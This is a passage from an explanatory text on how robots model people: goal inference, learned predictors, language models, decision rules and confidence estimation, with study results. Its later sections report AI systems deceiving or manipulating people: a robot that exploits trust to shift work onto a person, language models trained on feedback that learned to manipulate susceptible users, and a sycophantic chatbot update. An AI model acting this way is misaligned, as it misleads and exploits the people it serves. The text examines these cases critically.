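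Callaghan and colleagues did not test a first-order learner, because the teacher always knows the rule and a model of the teacher's beliefs about it would add nothing. In the false-belief tests with a moved toy, by contrast, the whole benefit comes from the first-order model. The benefit of each order therefore depends on whose knowledge can be wrong in the task.

The study compared the second-order model with two zeroth-order learners. Both zeroth-order learners sometimes made two statements about their confidence instead of one, so that saying less would not put them at a disadvantage. One did this when the second-order model would have detected a mistaken belief, and the other did it at random. The analysis covered 30 of the 35 people recruited.

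After two-statement feedback, the teacher's next card was significantly more informative with the second-order learner than with either of the others. Teachers also rated the second-order learner's feedback as more useful, at 3.62 on average against 3.14 for each of the others. Timing alone also had an effect. After single statements, the zeroth-order learner did better with borrowed timing than with random timing. But the learners did not differ significantly in how long sessions took, how long teachers deliberated or how confident teachers felt, and many teachers said they could not tell the learners apart.

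That is a small gain for such a demanding model, though the task was simple enough that many people taught well anyway. A second-order model seems most worthwhile when a person's mistake about the robot could be dangerous, for example when someone reaches under its arm because they think it has seen them.

### Predictors learned from recorded behaviour

In behaviour cloning, a designer trains a neural network on recorded pairs of situation and action until it can predict the action from the situation. The method needs no list of goals and assumes nothing about the person's rationality, but it assumes that future situations will resemble the recorded ones.

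Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, describe such methods as brittle and needing a lot of data, because they involve learning what someone would do in every possible state and often overfit to particular environments. For a grid world with only six actions, they generated 50,000 situation–action pairs from ten scripted agents and trained the network on 90 per cent of the runs. Most of the work is done before the model is used, since a prediction takes only one pass through the network.

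The network's output does not show whether the input resembles anything in its training data. Its final calculation usually turns a score for each action into a probability with the same exponential formula as the noisily rational model, in which only the differences between scores matter. A network trained on people making tea will therefore still assign probabilities to its three tea-making actions when someone has just slipped on a wet floor. If one score is much higher than the others, that action gets a probability near 1, however unfamiliar the situation is.

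With any model that gives probabilities, the robot can work out how improbable a person's step was once they have taken it. But it needs the prediction earlier, to decide where to put its arm. As part of setting an alarm, designers can add a separate detector that compares new situations with the training data.

A robot's performance can drop sharply with partners unlike those it trained with. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot arm built a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each could see only their own two-dimensional picture of the target, taken from opposite sides, and the structure had to match both. One version of the robot used a policy trained by playing with another learned policy. In simulation, it finished all ten games with a partner of its own kind but none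 of ten with a partner run by a language model. With people, it finished once in five attempts, and the other four participants gave up in frustration. The policy chose the robot's actions and did not predict people's, but it too had learned what to expect from partners from a narrow set of examples.

### Language models inside inverse planning

A language model is trained on descriptions of many situations, so it can suggest goals that the designer did not list and estimate how someone with each goal would act. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model for both. In the full version of the method, ordinary code then combines the estimates by Bayes' rule.

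The main test resembles the food-truck scenario. A person sees an open Chinese restaurant, walks on until a Japanese one comes into view, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the person probably wanted Japanese food most and Chinese second. The method assigned this hypothesis, one of 20, a probability of 48.4 per cent. GPT-4o, the language model the method uses, assigned it 11.9 per cent when prompted to reason step by step and 1.2 per cent when asked directly.

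Gelpí and colleagues then compared seven language models over ten such walks. With the full method, all seven models' estimates correlated significantly with those of an exact Bayesian calculation, reaching 0.94 for GPT-4o. When the language model also had to do the final arithmetic, only three models' estimates correlated significantly. Doing the arithmetic in ordinary code takes little computation and helped the smaller models most.

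The questions in a harder test were about what people in a simulated flat were looking for. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its overall column also includes another type of question.

| Method | Person's belief true | Person's belief false | Belief updated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 asked directly | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| Earlier inverse planner with a tuned language model | 77.3 | 68.0 | 30.7 | 61.7 |
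| Gelpí and colleagues' method with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |
| People | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |

The method had the best overall score, but when the person's belief was false, it did barely better than GPT-4 alone and far worse than the earlier planner. It might therefore be the wrong choice for a robot that has to recognise false beliefs, such as when someone doesn't know that something has moved.

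The full method is also slow, because it calls the language model separately for every hypothesis at every step. And a generated list can still omit the true goal. The restaurant list partly guards against this by including the hypothesis that the person chooses at random. In the kitchen, suppose the robot adds "steps at random" to its two goals with a starting probability of 0.1. That probability falls to 0.03 after the two kettle steps, then rises to 0.40 after the first door step and 0.93 after the second. The robot still can't tell where the person is going, but it no longer assigns a high probability to the kettle.

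Mangalindan and colleagues used a similar design on a real robot in the building task, with four possible target pictures in place of goals. Fixed rules check every move the robot proposes, so a wrong guess about the person cannot make it attempt a physically impossible placement.

Participants needed 5.2 steps on average with this system and 6.4 with the same system without goal inference. Their average trust score rose from 68.6 beforehand to 84.9 with goal inference and 81.1 without it. All five participants finished with both versions. With so few people, these results are only weak evidence that goal inference helped, especially since both versions could talk to the person about the plan. The average probability the robot assigned to the correct picture rose at each update, but there were only two updates per game. The researchers leave calibrated uncertainty to future work, so a planner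 should not yet use these probabilities to set a safety margin.

### Behaviour as a short program

Much everyday behaviour is routine, and a robot may be able to predict it without inferring anyone's goal. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* introduces ROTE, a method in which a language model is given someone's observed actions and writes roughly 30 short Python programs that might produce them. Each program predicts one action per step. The method gives that action most of the probability, divides a small remainder among the other actions, and ranks the programs by Bayes' rule.

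Unlike the noisily rational model, a program can keep track of what has already happened. Suppose two programs for the kitchen, "keep going to the kettle" and "go to the kettle, then leave", each give their predicted step a probability of 0.9 and the other two steps 0.05 each. Even if the second program starts with a probability of only 0.01, its probability rises to 0.77 after the four observed steps, and it predicts that the person will continue towards the door.

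Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a language model asked directly for the next action and with AutoToM, which combines a language model with inverse planning. These are the best accuracies for each method:

| Method | Scripted agents in a grid, several steps ahead | People in a grid, several steps ahead | Simulated household assistant, next tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 0.522 | 0.329 | 0.537 |
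| Language model asked directly | 0.340 | 0.176 | 0.333 |
| AutoToM | 0.202 | 0.156 | 0.050 |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than behaviour cloning. Its programs still worked, though less well, when the same scripted agent moved to a new grid. The first prediction is slow because ROTE has to write the programs, but running them afterwards takes very little time. The other language-model methods must generate new text for every step.

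These results are promising, but ROTE still mispredicted human behaviour two times in three. On the same behaviour, both rivals were close to chance, since random guessing among the six grid actions would score about 0.17. AutoToM scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, which suggests it did not run properly with them, so this is a weak test of inverse planning. The people in the grid were also acting out patterns such as patrolling the walls, which favours a method that looks for routines. Human observers predicted the next moves about as well as ROTE overall, but did better when the person was pursuing a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

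When a program fails, a designer can at least count its wrong predictions and read the code. Reading the code may not reveal the fault, because the language model's description of the observed behaviour can be wrong. In one published example, the model summarised an agent on a regular patrol as exploring at random.

### Do language models reason about minds?

A language model may answer false-belief questions correctly because it keeps track of what each person knows, or because the questions resemble many in its training data. Gelpí and colleagues recount that early models did poorly on such tests and later ones did much better, which some researchers took as a significant advance. In 2023, Ullman and, separately, Shapira and colleagues found that small changes to the questions could drastically reduce the number of correct answers. They concluded that the models might be relying on shortcuts.

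The restaurant experiment includes a more recent test of the same kind. In a second version, the person takes the same walk but the Japanese restaurant is open, so the walk no longer shows a preference for Japanese food. The probability of that preference should fall sharply. It fell from 48.4 to 0.3 per cent with the full method, but barely changed when GPT-4o answered directly, going from 1.2 to 1.9 per cent.

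This may be weaker evidence for shallow pattern matching than it looks, because the same GPT-4o supplied the estimates that made the full method work. It gave a sensible answer when asked what a person who wanted Japanese food would do next, but it failed to combine many such answers into one judgement. So the choice between "reasons about minds" and "matches patterns" may be too crude. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may well pass this test.

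Researchers do not agree on what passing a theory-of-mind test would establish. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind for AI (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), reports that scientists and engineers disagree widely about what counts as theory of mind, and about whether a machine's version needs the same causes as the human one. Geoff Bird, a psychologist who spoke at the workshop, called for abandoning inadequate tests and stressed that the ability should generalise across contexts.

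A robot's designer can act without settling this. If a model relies on familiar patterns, it will tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, where people are most likely to depart from the robot's expectations. A good benchmark score is then weak evidence about the cases that matter most. The designer can test for such reliance by changing one fact that should alter the prediction, such as whether the person saw the tin move, and checking that the prediction changes. Rewording the description without changing any facts should leave the prediction the same. Asking the language model for a separate estimate under each goal also helps, because an engineer can then see which estimate was wrong.

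### Matching the model to the task

A level 1 model and a generous distance may be enough for a robot that only passes people in a corridor, because a better prediction would seldom change what the robot does. A level 2 profile suits slow, recurring choices, such as which mug to fetch, where a mistake does little harm and the robot can collect more data the next day. Level 3 suits an arm that moves close to a person who has a few likely destinations. The list of goals can be short enough for the model to run in time, and a run of improbable steps can alert the robot to behaviour the model does not cover.

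Level 4 is worth the extra effort when people visibly adjust to the robot, as in handovers, narrow doorways and teaching. It should run alongside a simpler model, because Peltola and colleagues' planner model did badly with people who were not planning. A learned predictor makes sense in a fixed place with plenty of recordings, as long as a separate detector flags situations the recordings don't cover. Programs suit repeated chores.

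Language models are currently better suited to use between movements than during them. While nobody is near the counter, a language model could add the sink, the bin and the door to the robot's list of places people go in a kitchen. The robot could then pass the longer list to a fast level 3 planner before the next person comes in.

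## Choosing the robot's actions from the model

To choose an action, a robot needs a prediction of what the person will do. It also needs to know how much good each action would do if the prediction is right, and how much harm if it is wrong. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected value, which the robot calculates by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

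Suppose the kitchen robot can help by filling the kettle or by opening the cupboard. Correct help is worth 1. Wrong help is worth −2, since it gets in the way and somebody has to undo it. Waiting is worth 0. The robot can also ask what the person wants and then help correctly, which is worth 0.9 because the question is a small interruption. If p is the probability that the person wants the kettle, then

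value of filling the kettle = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

| Steps seen so far | Probability of the kettle | Fill the kettle | Ask first | Wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | Ask |
| Kettle | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0 | Ask |
| Kettle, kettle | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | Help |
| Kettle, kettle, door | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | Help |
| Kettle, kettle, door, door | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | Help |

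Filling the kettle is better than waiting when p is above 0.67, but better than asking only when p is above 0.97, so a robot that can ask should guess much less often than one that can't.

In the last two rows, the robot still computes 0.95 while the person walks to the door. The arithmetic is correct, but p divides the probability between the two listed goals only, and leaving is not one of them. If the person is leaving, filling the kettle is worth −2.

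Even slight doubt about the list can change the decision. Let q be the probability that the person wants neither thing, in which case any help is wrong and a question carries a penalty of 0.1. After two kettle steps, asking is better than helping if q exceeds about 0.024. If the list included the "steps at random" goal, with its starting probability of 0.1, the robot would ask after the two kettle steps (q = 0.03) and again after the first door step (q = 0.40). After the second door step (q = 0.93) it would wait, because even a question would probably be a nuisance.

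### Help that the person may not want

In *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots*, Görür, Rosman and colleagues designed a robot that allows for doubt about whether a person wants something and whether they want help getting it. They point out that most models of a person's plan assume that everything the person does serves a goal the robot knows about, and that people always accept help. But someone looking at a TV remote may not want it, or may want to pick it up themselves.

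Their system tracks each action the person might be carrying out and estimates whether it is ready, not ready, in progress, in need of help, aborted or done. It bases each estimate on whether the conditions for the action hold, whether the person's movements are relevant to it, whether its effects have appeared, and how the person reacted to the robot. In their example, someone makes relevant movements but cannot yet complete the action, so the estimate changes from "in progress" to "help needed" and the robot offers help. When the person disapproves and does something irrelevant to the action, the estimate changes to "aborted", which also covers actions the person never intended.

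A POMDP planner combines these estimates and chooses what the robot does. The robot receives a reward if the person approves of its action and a penalty if they disapprove, so it has to be fairly sure before it offers anything. If the person refuses, or their intention is unknown, the robot should stay where it is and let the person act.

The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. The action estimates were 94 per cent accurate on 100 sequences generated by the same model, which shows only that the software is consistent with itself. Görür and colleagues left tests on real human data to future work. The robot also detects that its offer was unwelcome only after making it, which could be too late when an arm is about to move near someone's hand.

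*Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) tested a robot helper on people playing a memory game, in which a player turns over two of 24 cards at a time, looking for pairs. The robot can say nothing, suggest a row or column, or name the exact card. It learned which to do by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn more reward. It trained with simulated forgetful players and distinguished 48 situations by the stage of the game, its own last hint and the player's last result. Before the player's first card, staying silent earned far more reward than any hint, because too much help makes a game boring.

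A separate layer then chose which card to hint at. It was designed on the assumption that a player who keeps turning over the shark is looking for the other shark, so the robot hinted at that card and explained why. Half of the 56 participants played with this robot. The others played with one that used the same learned policy but gave random hints for the first card and never gave reasons.

| Average per participant | With theory of mind | Without |
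|---|---|---|
| Turns to finish | 55 | 58 |
| Time to finish (seconds) | 159 | 187 |
| Help received per turn (the robot's own scale) | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Share of hints followed | 92% | 86% |

The group whose robot used theory of mind did better with less help, but the gain in turns is small and is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test. Andriella and colleagues did not correct for testing many outcomes, and they call the findings indicative. They also acknowledge that explanations alone may have made a difference. Random hints are a weak comparison, because a robot that pointed to the least-seen match without mentioning what the player was looking for might have done as well.

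### Fitting in, finding out and influencing

So far the robot has taken the person's behaviour as given and adapted to it. In the kitchen, for example, it keeps its arm off the path the person will probably take. The robot can also use the same user model to find out more about the person, or to change what they do.

The robot can find out the person's goal passively, by watching. Before the person has moved, asking has an expected value of 0.9. If the robot watched two steps first, both would be towards the same goal about 77 per cent of the time, and it could then help, with an expected value of 0.95. Otherwise it could still ask. Watching first has an expected value of about 0.935 overall, so it is better than asking immediately if the delay lowers that value by less than 0.035. The robot could also find out actively, by moving its arm slightly towards the cupboard and seeing whether the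 person objects.

The robot might influence the person by resting its arm across the cupboard so that they go to the kettle instead. A single movement can do all of these things, and the person can't easily tell which the designer intended.

### Planning on the person's reaction

Autonomous cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and stay out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes the cars defensive and hard for others to understand. This approach also ignores how drivers respond to the car. A car may wait a long time for a gap in heavy traffic when edging over would have led another driver to make room.

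Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains the method at length. In principle the car and the driver are playing a game in which each tries to anticipate the other. Solving such a game takes far too much computation, and people don't appear to solve games in everyday tasks anyway. Sadigh therefore assumes that the driver can tell what the car is about to do over the next moments, and chooses the best response to it:

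driver's response to plan c = the actions d that maximise R_driver(c, d)

car's plan = the c that maximises R_car(c, driver's response to c)

R_driver and R_car are rewards, numerical scores for how well things go for the driver and the car. The driver's reward depends on staying on the road and in lane, and on speed, heading and distance from other cars. Sadigh estimated the weight of each of these features from one person's driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. While searching for a plan, the program calculates how a small change in the car's movements would change the driver's best response. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, then plans again.

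When the car's reward included slowing the other driver down, it merged in front of them. To move a driver into another lane, it straddled two lanes and left the third open. To let a driver go first at a junction, it backed up slightly. Nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually. Ten people then drove against the car in a simulator. Their behaviour shifted significantly in the intended direction in all three situations, though not exactly as the model predicted.

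Drivers respond differently, so Sadigh extended the method to let the car learn what type of driver it is dealing with. The car's reward now includes a term for information, equal to the expected fall in entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the car's probabilities are spread over the possible types of driver. With this term, the car nudges towards the next lane to see whether the driver there is paying attention, because an attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not. In a test, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The car that nudged identified both states significantly better than one that only watched. It also backed off when the driver was distracted.

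Sadigh reports that during the experiments, the probing car sometimes came dangerously close to the other vehicle and even collided with it. She attributes this to a reward that gave safety too little weight. That may be right, but testing whether drivers are paying attention will always be most dangerous with inattentive drivers.

Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that a car using these methods was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles. All the driving described here was in simple simulators with one other driver. Sadigh notes that it is unclear even how to set up the problem when several drivers react to each other.

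### A robot that exploits trust

People watching a robot usually assume it is simply doing its job as well as it can. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) asked what a robot would do if its model of the user included that assumption.

In their example, a robot and a person set a table. Both want more plates on it, and both would rather the other carried them. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, there are two turns, and they cannot carry at the same time. Each one's score is the number of plates on the table, minus a personal cost times the square of the number of plates they carry in each turn. The robot's cost is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, but the person doesn't know the robot's cost.

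When a robot's cost is below one third, its best straightforward choice is to bring two plates a turn. So if it brings only one, a trusting person concludes that carrying is harder for the robot than it really is, and takes over.

| What the robot does | Plates on the table | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as if the person knew its cost | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Uses the person's trust | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

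The robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up one plate short. The robot deceives the person because it maximises its score using an accurate model of a trusting person, although its code contains no instruction to deceive.

Suspicion helps the person only sometimes. If they suspect a trick and already think carrying is probably easy for the robot, one plate will not change their mind, and the robot has to carry all four. If they start with no idea how hard carrying is for the robot, even a fully rational person ends up carrying two plates.

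Losey and Sadigh then tested the idea on ten volunteers, aged 18 to 29. Each volunteer used a keyboard to work with a virtual robot to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. The robot always helped in five trials, and in the other five it pushed the pendulum off balance at the start. Half of the volunteers began with the version that always helped, and half with the other. Both versions were supposed to keep the pendulum upright, but the aim was also to get people to take part.

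When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people applied force for significantly more of the time, and the pendulum stayed upright for significantly less of it. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and 3.45 for the one that unbalanced it. Yet people felt they understood the two robots about equally well, at 5.45 and 5.05 respectively, and did not notice that they had misjudged the second robot's goal.

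That last result is the most worrying in the study, and also the best supported. The rise in effort is harder to interpret, because a falling pendulum needs more correction regardless of what people think of the robot. A fair comparison would have included an equal push from another source. The researchers also wrote the unbalancing rule by hand, inspired by their theory, so the experiment tests how people respond to such behaviour, not whether a planner would find it on its own. In their simulations of two agents pushing a table, a planner did find similar behaviour, first pulling the table away from the goal to convince the simulated person to take over.

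### Why optimisation finds the model's errors

A robot that picks the plan with the highest predicted value tends to pick one whose value the model overestimates. Suppose it compares ten plans that are all really worth 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The chance that all ten are too low is 1 in 1,024. The robot will therefore almost always choose a plan that it expects to be worth 0.7, and get 0.5. If it had only one plan to consider, its estimate would be right on average.

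Comparing more plans makes this worse. If the model is badly wrong about one plan in 1,000, a robot that compares ten plans will come across such an error in about 1 per cent of its searches. A robot that compares 10,000 will almost certainly come across one, and if the error makes the plan look good, the robot will choose that plan.

Plans that rely on a person's reaction are especially vulnerable to this problem. If a car's model predicts that the driver behind will brake, merging close in front of them looks both safe and quick. The more the model exaggerates how readily people brake, the better the manoeuvre scores. The data used to build the model may not reveal the exaggeration. Sadigh's demonstrations came from someone driving among cars that followed fixed routes, so they contained no examples of a driver responding to a car that was trying to influence them.

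Losey and Sadigh measured the effect of such an error in the table-pushing simulation. When the simulated person learned from the robot's behaviour, pulling the table away at first improved their combined performance. When the person did not learn from it, the pull was wasted, and the robot could do worse than one that did not try to influence the person. The harm was smaller when the robot assumed a faster learner, because it then made fewer misleading movements. If designers are unsure how a person will respond, they should probably keep any attempt at influence small.

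A robot's influence on people can also hide a fault in its model. If the robot predicts that a person will go to the kettle and then blocks the cupboard, the person's behaviour will fit the model, but only because the robot left them little choice. Engineers should therefore record what the robot was doing when each prediction succeeded.

### Small errors about behaviour, large errors about wishes

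A robot that helps someone repeatedly may use their behaviour to work out what they want in general, then plan from that in new situations. This step is fragile. With two options, the noisily rational formula gives

difference in value = ln(P₁ / P₂) / β

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of choosing each option, and ln is the natural logarithm. With β = 2, someone who goes to the door instead of the kettle once in 1,000 times appears to value it 3.5 less. For someone who goes once in a million times, the gap is 6.9. The two people behave differently less than once in 1,000 occasions, yet the second appears to dislike the door twice as much. Making the door choice rarer still would widen the gap without limit.

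In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that small, deliberately constructed biases in behaviour can make the error in the inferred reward arbitrarily large. But they found assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which this error grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model reliably improves the inference.

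Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They examined how far real behaviour could differ from the standard assumptions, including the noisily rational model, before the inferred reward went badly wrong, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

The two results are compatible, because one is that the inference is safe under certain conditions and the other is that the usual models offer little protection in general. For a designer, the kind of error matters as well as its size. Suppose someone chooses the kettle over the cupboard 88 per cent of the time. With β = 2, the robot infers that they value the kettle by 1 more. If β should have been 1, the true gap is 2, but the robot is still right that they prefer the kettle. If the person would rather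 have biscuits from the cupboard, and avoids it only because the robot's arm hangs beside it, the robot wrongly infers that they prefer the kettle, and more observations of the same kind will only make it more certain.

Such a robot might predict correctly for months, since the person does keep going to the kettle. The mistake would show only when something changed, for example if the robot moved to another corner or threw out the biscuits.

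### Learning to manipulate

Influence becomes manipulation when it works by misleading people or exploiting a weakness in their judgement. An optimiser can end up manipulating people without being instructed to, if doing so raises its score.

The kitchen robot's four values give it a small incentive to interfere. Suppose it can block the cupboard without a penalty, and everyone then goes to the kettle. Its help is then always correct, which is worth 1, while asking is worth only 0.9. The score rewards help that matches where the person goes, even if the robot caused them to go there. A designer could instead score the help against what the person wanted when they came in, but the robot can only estimate that, using the same user model.

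User approval is an unreliable measure of whether people are happy, because a system can learn to earn it through manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned manipulative and deceptive ways to earn good ratings. When only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the problem. Extra safety training, and using another model to filter out bad responses, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

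The users in that experiment were simulated, but a milder version of the problem soon appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the update had made the model too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

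In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A system trained on those ratings would learn to give more of the same advice.

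None of these experiments involved a physical robot. But a robot that learns from approval would have the same incentive and more ways to act on it, because it can move objects and block paths as well as talk.

### The case for influence

A robot that shares a space with people cannot avoid influencing them. Even a car that always gives way changes what people do, because they learn to go first. Designers may as well make that influence beneficial. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes planned influence as making cars more assertive and efficient and, in many settings, safer. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the idea to whole roads. It works out the most efficient assignment of vehicles to lanes, then has autonomous cars nudge human drivers towards it.

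Losey and Sadigh make a similar argument for rehabilitation. Patients can come to rely on a robot that helps too much. A robot that sometimes withholds help may influence them to do more of the exercise themselves, which serves their own long-term aim.

The usual reply is that the robot's score can differ from the person's interests even when the intentions are good. In the table-pushing simulation, misleading the person improved the score for both sides, while in the plate example the same approach to planning left the person worse off. The person affected may not be able to tell these cases apart. The driver who brakes for a merging car may also gain nothing from smoother traffic, and never agreed to help create it.

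Openness seems a better test of these tactics than good intentions. A car that edges towards a gap shows what it intends to do, and a driver who understood the tactic might still let it in. The plate trick works only if the person misunderstands why the robot brought only one. Openness doesn't guarantee fairness, since a fully rational person who doesn't know the robot's cost also ends up carrying plates. But it rules out tactics that would stop working once people knew about them. In rehabilitation, a therapist could tell patients beforehand that the robot will sometimes make the exercise harder, and why. Losey and Sadigh did not test whether people put in as much effort when they know this.

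## Measuring from moment to moment how far to trust the model

The kitchen robot kept planning to fill the kettle while the person walked to the door. It had fixed β at 2, so two very improbable steps did not weaken its predictions. Fisac and colleagues address this in their drone planner by re-estimating β after every step, and they call β the model confidence when it is used this way. A low β spreads the prediction over everything the person could do, so a run of steps that the model rates badly makes low values of β more likely, whatever the reason for the steps.

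### Estimating β along with the goal

The robot keeps a probability for every combination of a β value and a goal, and updates them all with Bayes' rule each time the person acts:

new P(β, goal) = P(action | β, goal) × old P(β, goal) / sum of the same product over every β and goal

This is the calculation used for goal inference, with β added as another unknown. β can be any number from zero upwards, but the robot has to finish the update before the person moves again, so Fisac and colleagues use only about ten values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This puts the values closer together where β is small and changes in it affect the probabilities more. In the kitchen example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 lifts the probability of the best step from 0.51 to 0.67, while raising it from 5 to 10 lifts it only from 0.993 to almost 1.

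If even this takes too long, the robot can keep a single running estimate of the other unknowns and apply Bayes' rule to β alone. The drone does this, estimating the person's walking speed by averaging recent measurements.

Two values of β are enough to show the effect in the kitchen. With β = 2, the robot predicts as before. With β = 0, it gives each of the three steps a probability of one third, whatever the person's goal. The robot starts by treating the two values of β as equally likely, and does the same for the two goals.

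| Observed step | Probability that β = 0 | Probability that the goal is the kettle | Predicted probability that the next step is towards the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Kettle | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Kettle | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Door | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Door | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The first door step accounts for most of the change in the robot's estimate of β. Just before it, the robot gives β = 0 a probability of 0.225 and β = 2 a probability of 0.775. A door step has probability 0.333 under β = 0 and 0.016 under β = 2. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.075 for β = 0 and 0.012 for β = 2, so the probability of β = 0 rises to 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.012), or 0.86. If β were fixed at 2, the last column would be 0.016 in every row.

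The robot's estimate of the goal changes too. Under β = 0 a person's steps carry no information about what they want, so as β = 0 becomes more probable, the two goals move back toward even odds. The robot would no longer fill the kettle after the first door step, because the expected value of doing so has dropped from 0.62 to −0.30. It would ask instead, which may be a small nuisance to someone who is leaving. The robot also becomes slower to help when the model is right, because it now needs to see four kettle steps instead of two before helping is better than asking.

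However long the person keeps walking towards the door, the predicted probability of another step towards it never rises above one third, because the door is still not among the goals in the model.

### Discounting old evidence

Old evidence can slow changes in the estimate of β, just as it slows the detection of a changed goal. Suppose the person takes ten steps towards the kettle before turning to the door. After those ten steps, the probability of β = 0 is about 0.0001, and the first step towards the door raises it only to 0.003. β = 0 becomes the more probable value after the third step towards the door.

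Fisac and colleagues therefore let the probabilities of the β values drift back towards equality between observations. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, use a version that is easy to write down:

probability before the next step = (1 − ε) × probability after the last step + ε × starting probability

With ε = 0.1, the probability of β = 0 is 0.03 after the ten kettle steps, and the first door step raises it to 0.64. Reacting this quickly also makes the robot overreact to stray steps. If the person takes just one step towards the door and then carries on to the kettle, the probability of β = 0 is still 0.21 two steps later. This probability also never settles below 0.03, so the robot always stays slightly cautious.

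### From confidence to a flight path

To plan a path, the drone has to predict where the person might be several steps ahead. It applies the noisily rational formula from the person's current position, then again from each position they might have reached, and so on, averaging over the values of β. This gives a probability map for each future moment. The probability stays in a narrow band leading to the goal when β is high and spreads quickly in every direction when β is low. In the kitchen, after the person has taken the two steps towards the door, the chance that at least one of their next three steps is also towards the door is 0.70 if the robot estimates β and 0.05 if it keeps β at 2.

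The planner rejects any point on the drone's path where the person has more than a 1 per cent chance of being too close at that moment. Calculating the exact risk of a whole path would take too long, so the planner uses the highest risk at any single moment instead. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to underestimate the risk, and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

For their main test, they used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, then replayed the walks while a simulated quadcopter flew to a target through the same space. They compared estimating β with fixing it at 0.05, so that the robot hardly trusts its model, or at 10, so that it trusts the model almost completely. For each flight, they measured how close the quadcopter came to the person and how long it took to reach the target.

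| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Person walks round a spill missing from the model | Estimated β generally kept farther away than either fixed value | Estimated β was faster than either |
| Person walks to two known goals, then to one missing from the model | Similar for all three | Estimated β was several seconds faster than either |

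The results support estimating β, though mostly for efficiency. Only the spill produced a clear difference in distance. Fisac and colleagues expected the drone with a fixed low β to be slower in the simplest setting, but it was not. They also chose fixed values from the two ends of the scale, so the experiment does not show how much better estimating β is than picking a sensible value in between. The people walked without the drone present, so they could not react to it.

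Surprisingly, the distrustful drone went closer to the people avoiding the spill than the drone that estimated β. The 1 per cent rule may be part of the reason. If a person were equally likely to be anywhere in the planning area, a square with sides of 3.66 metres, the chance of finding them in any one 30-centimetre square would be about 0.7 per cent, so the planner would let the drone fly almost anywhere. That is an extreme case, and the drone's allowance for its own flying errors makes the forbidden square larger. But it shows that a more spread-out prediction doesn't always make a robot more careful, because spreading the probability over more places leaves less of it in each.

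### Corrections the robot cannot explain

A robot can use the same method to decide when to stop learning from someone. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to show how they want the cup carried. The robot represents the person's wishes as weights on a few features of its movement, such as the cup's distance from the table. If the person is trying to turn the cup upright and the model has no feature for the cup's angle, an ordinary learning method will still attribute the push to one of the features it has. If the push also lowers the cup, the robot might conclude that the person wants it closer to the table.

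Estimating β jointly with all the weights is too slow while someone is pushing the arm. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from how efficient the push was:

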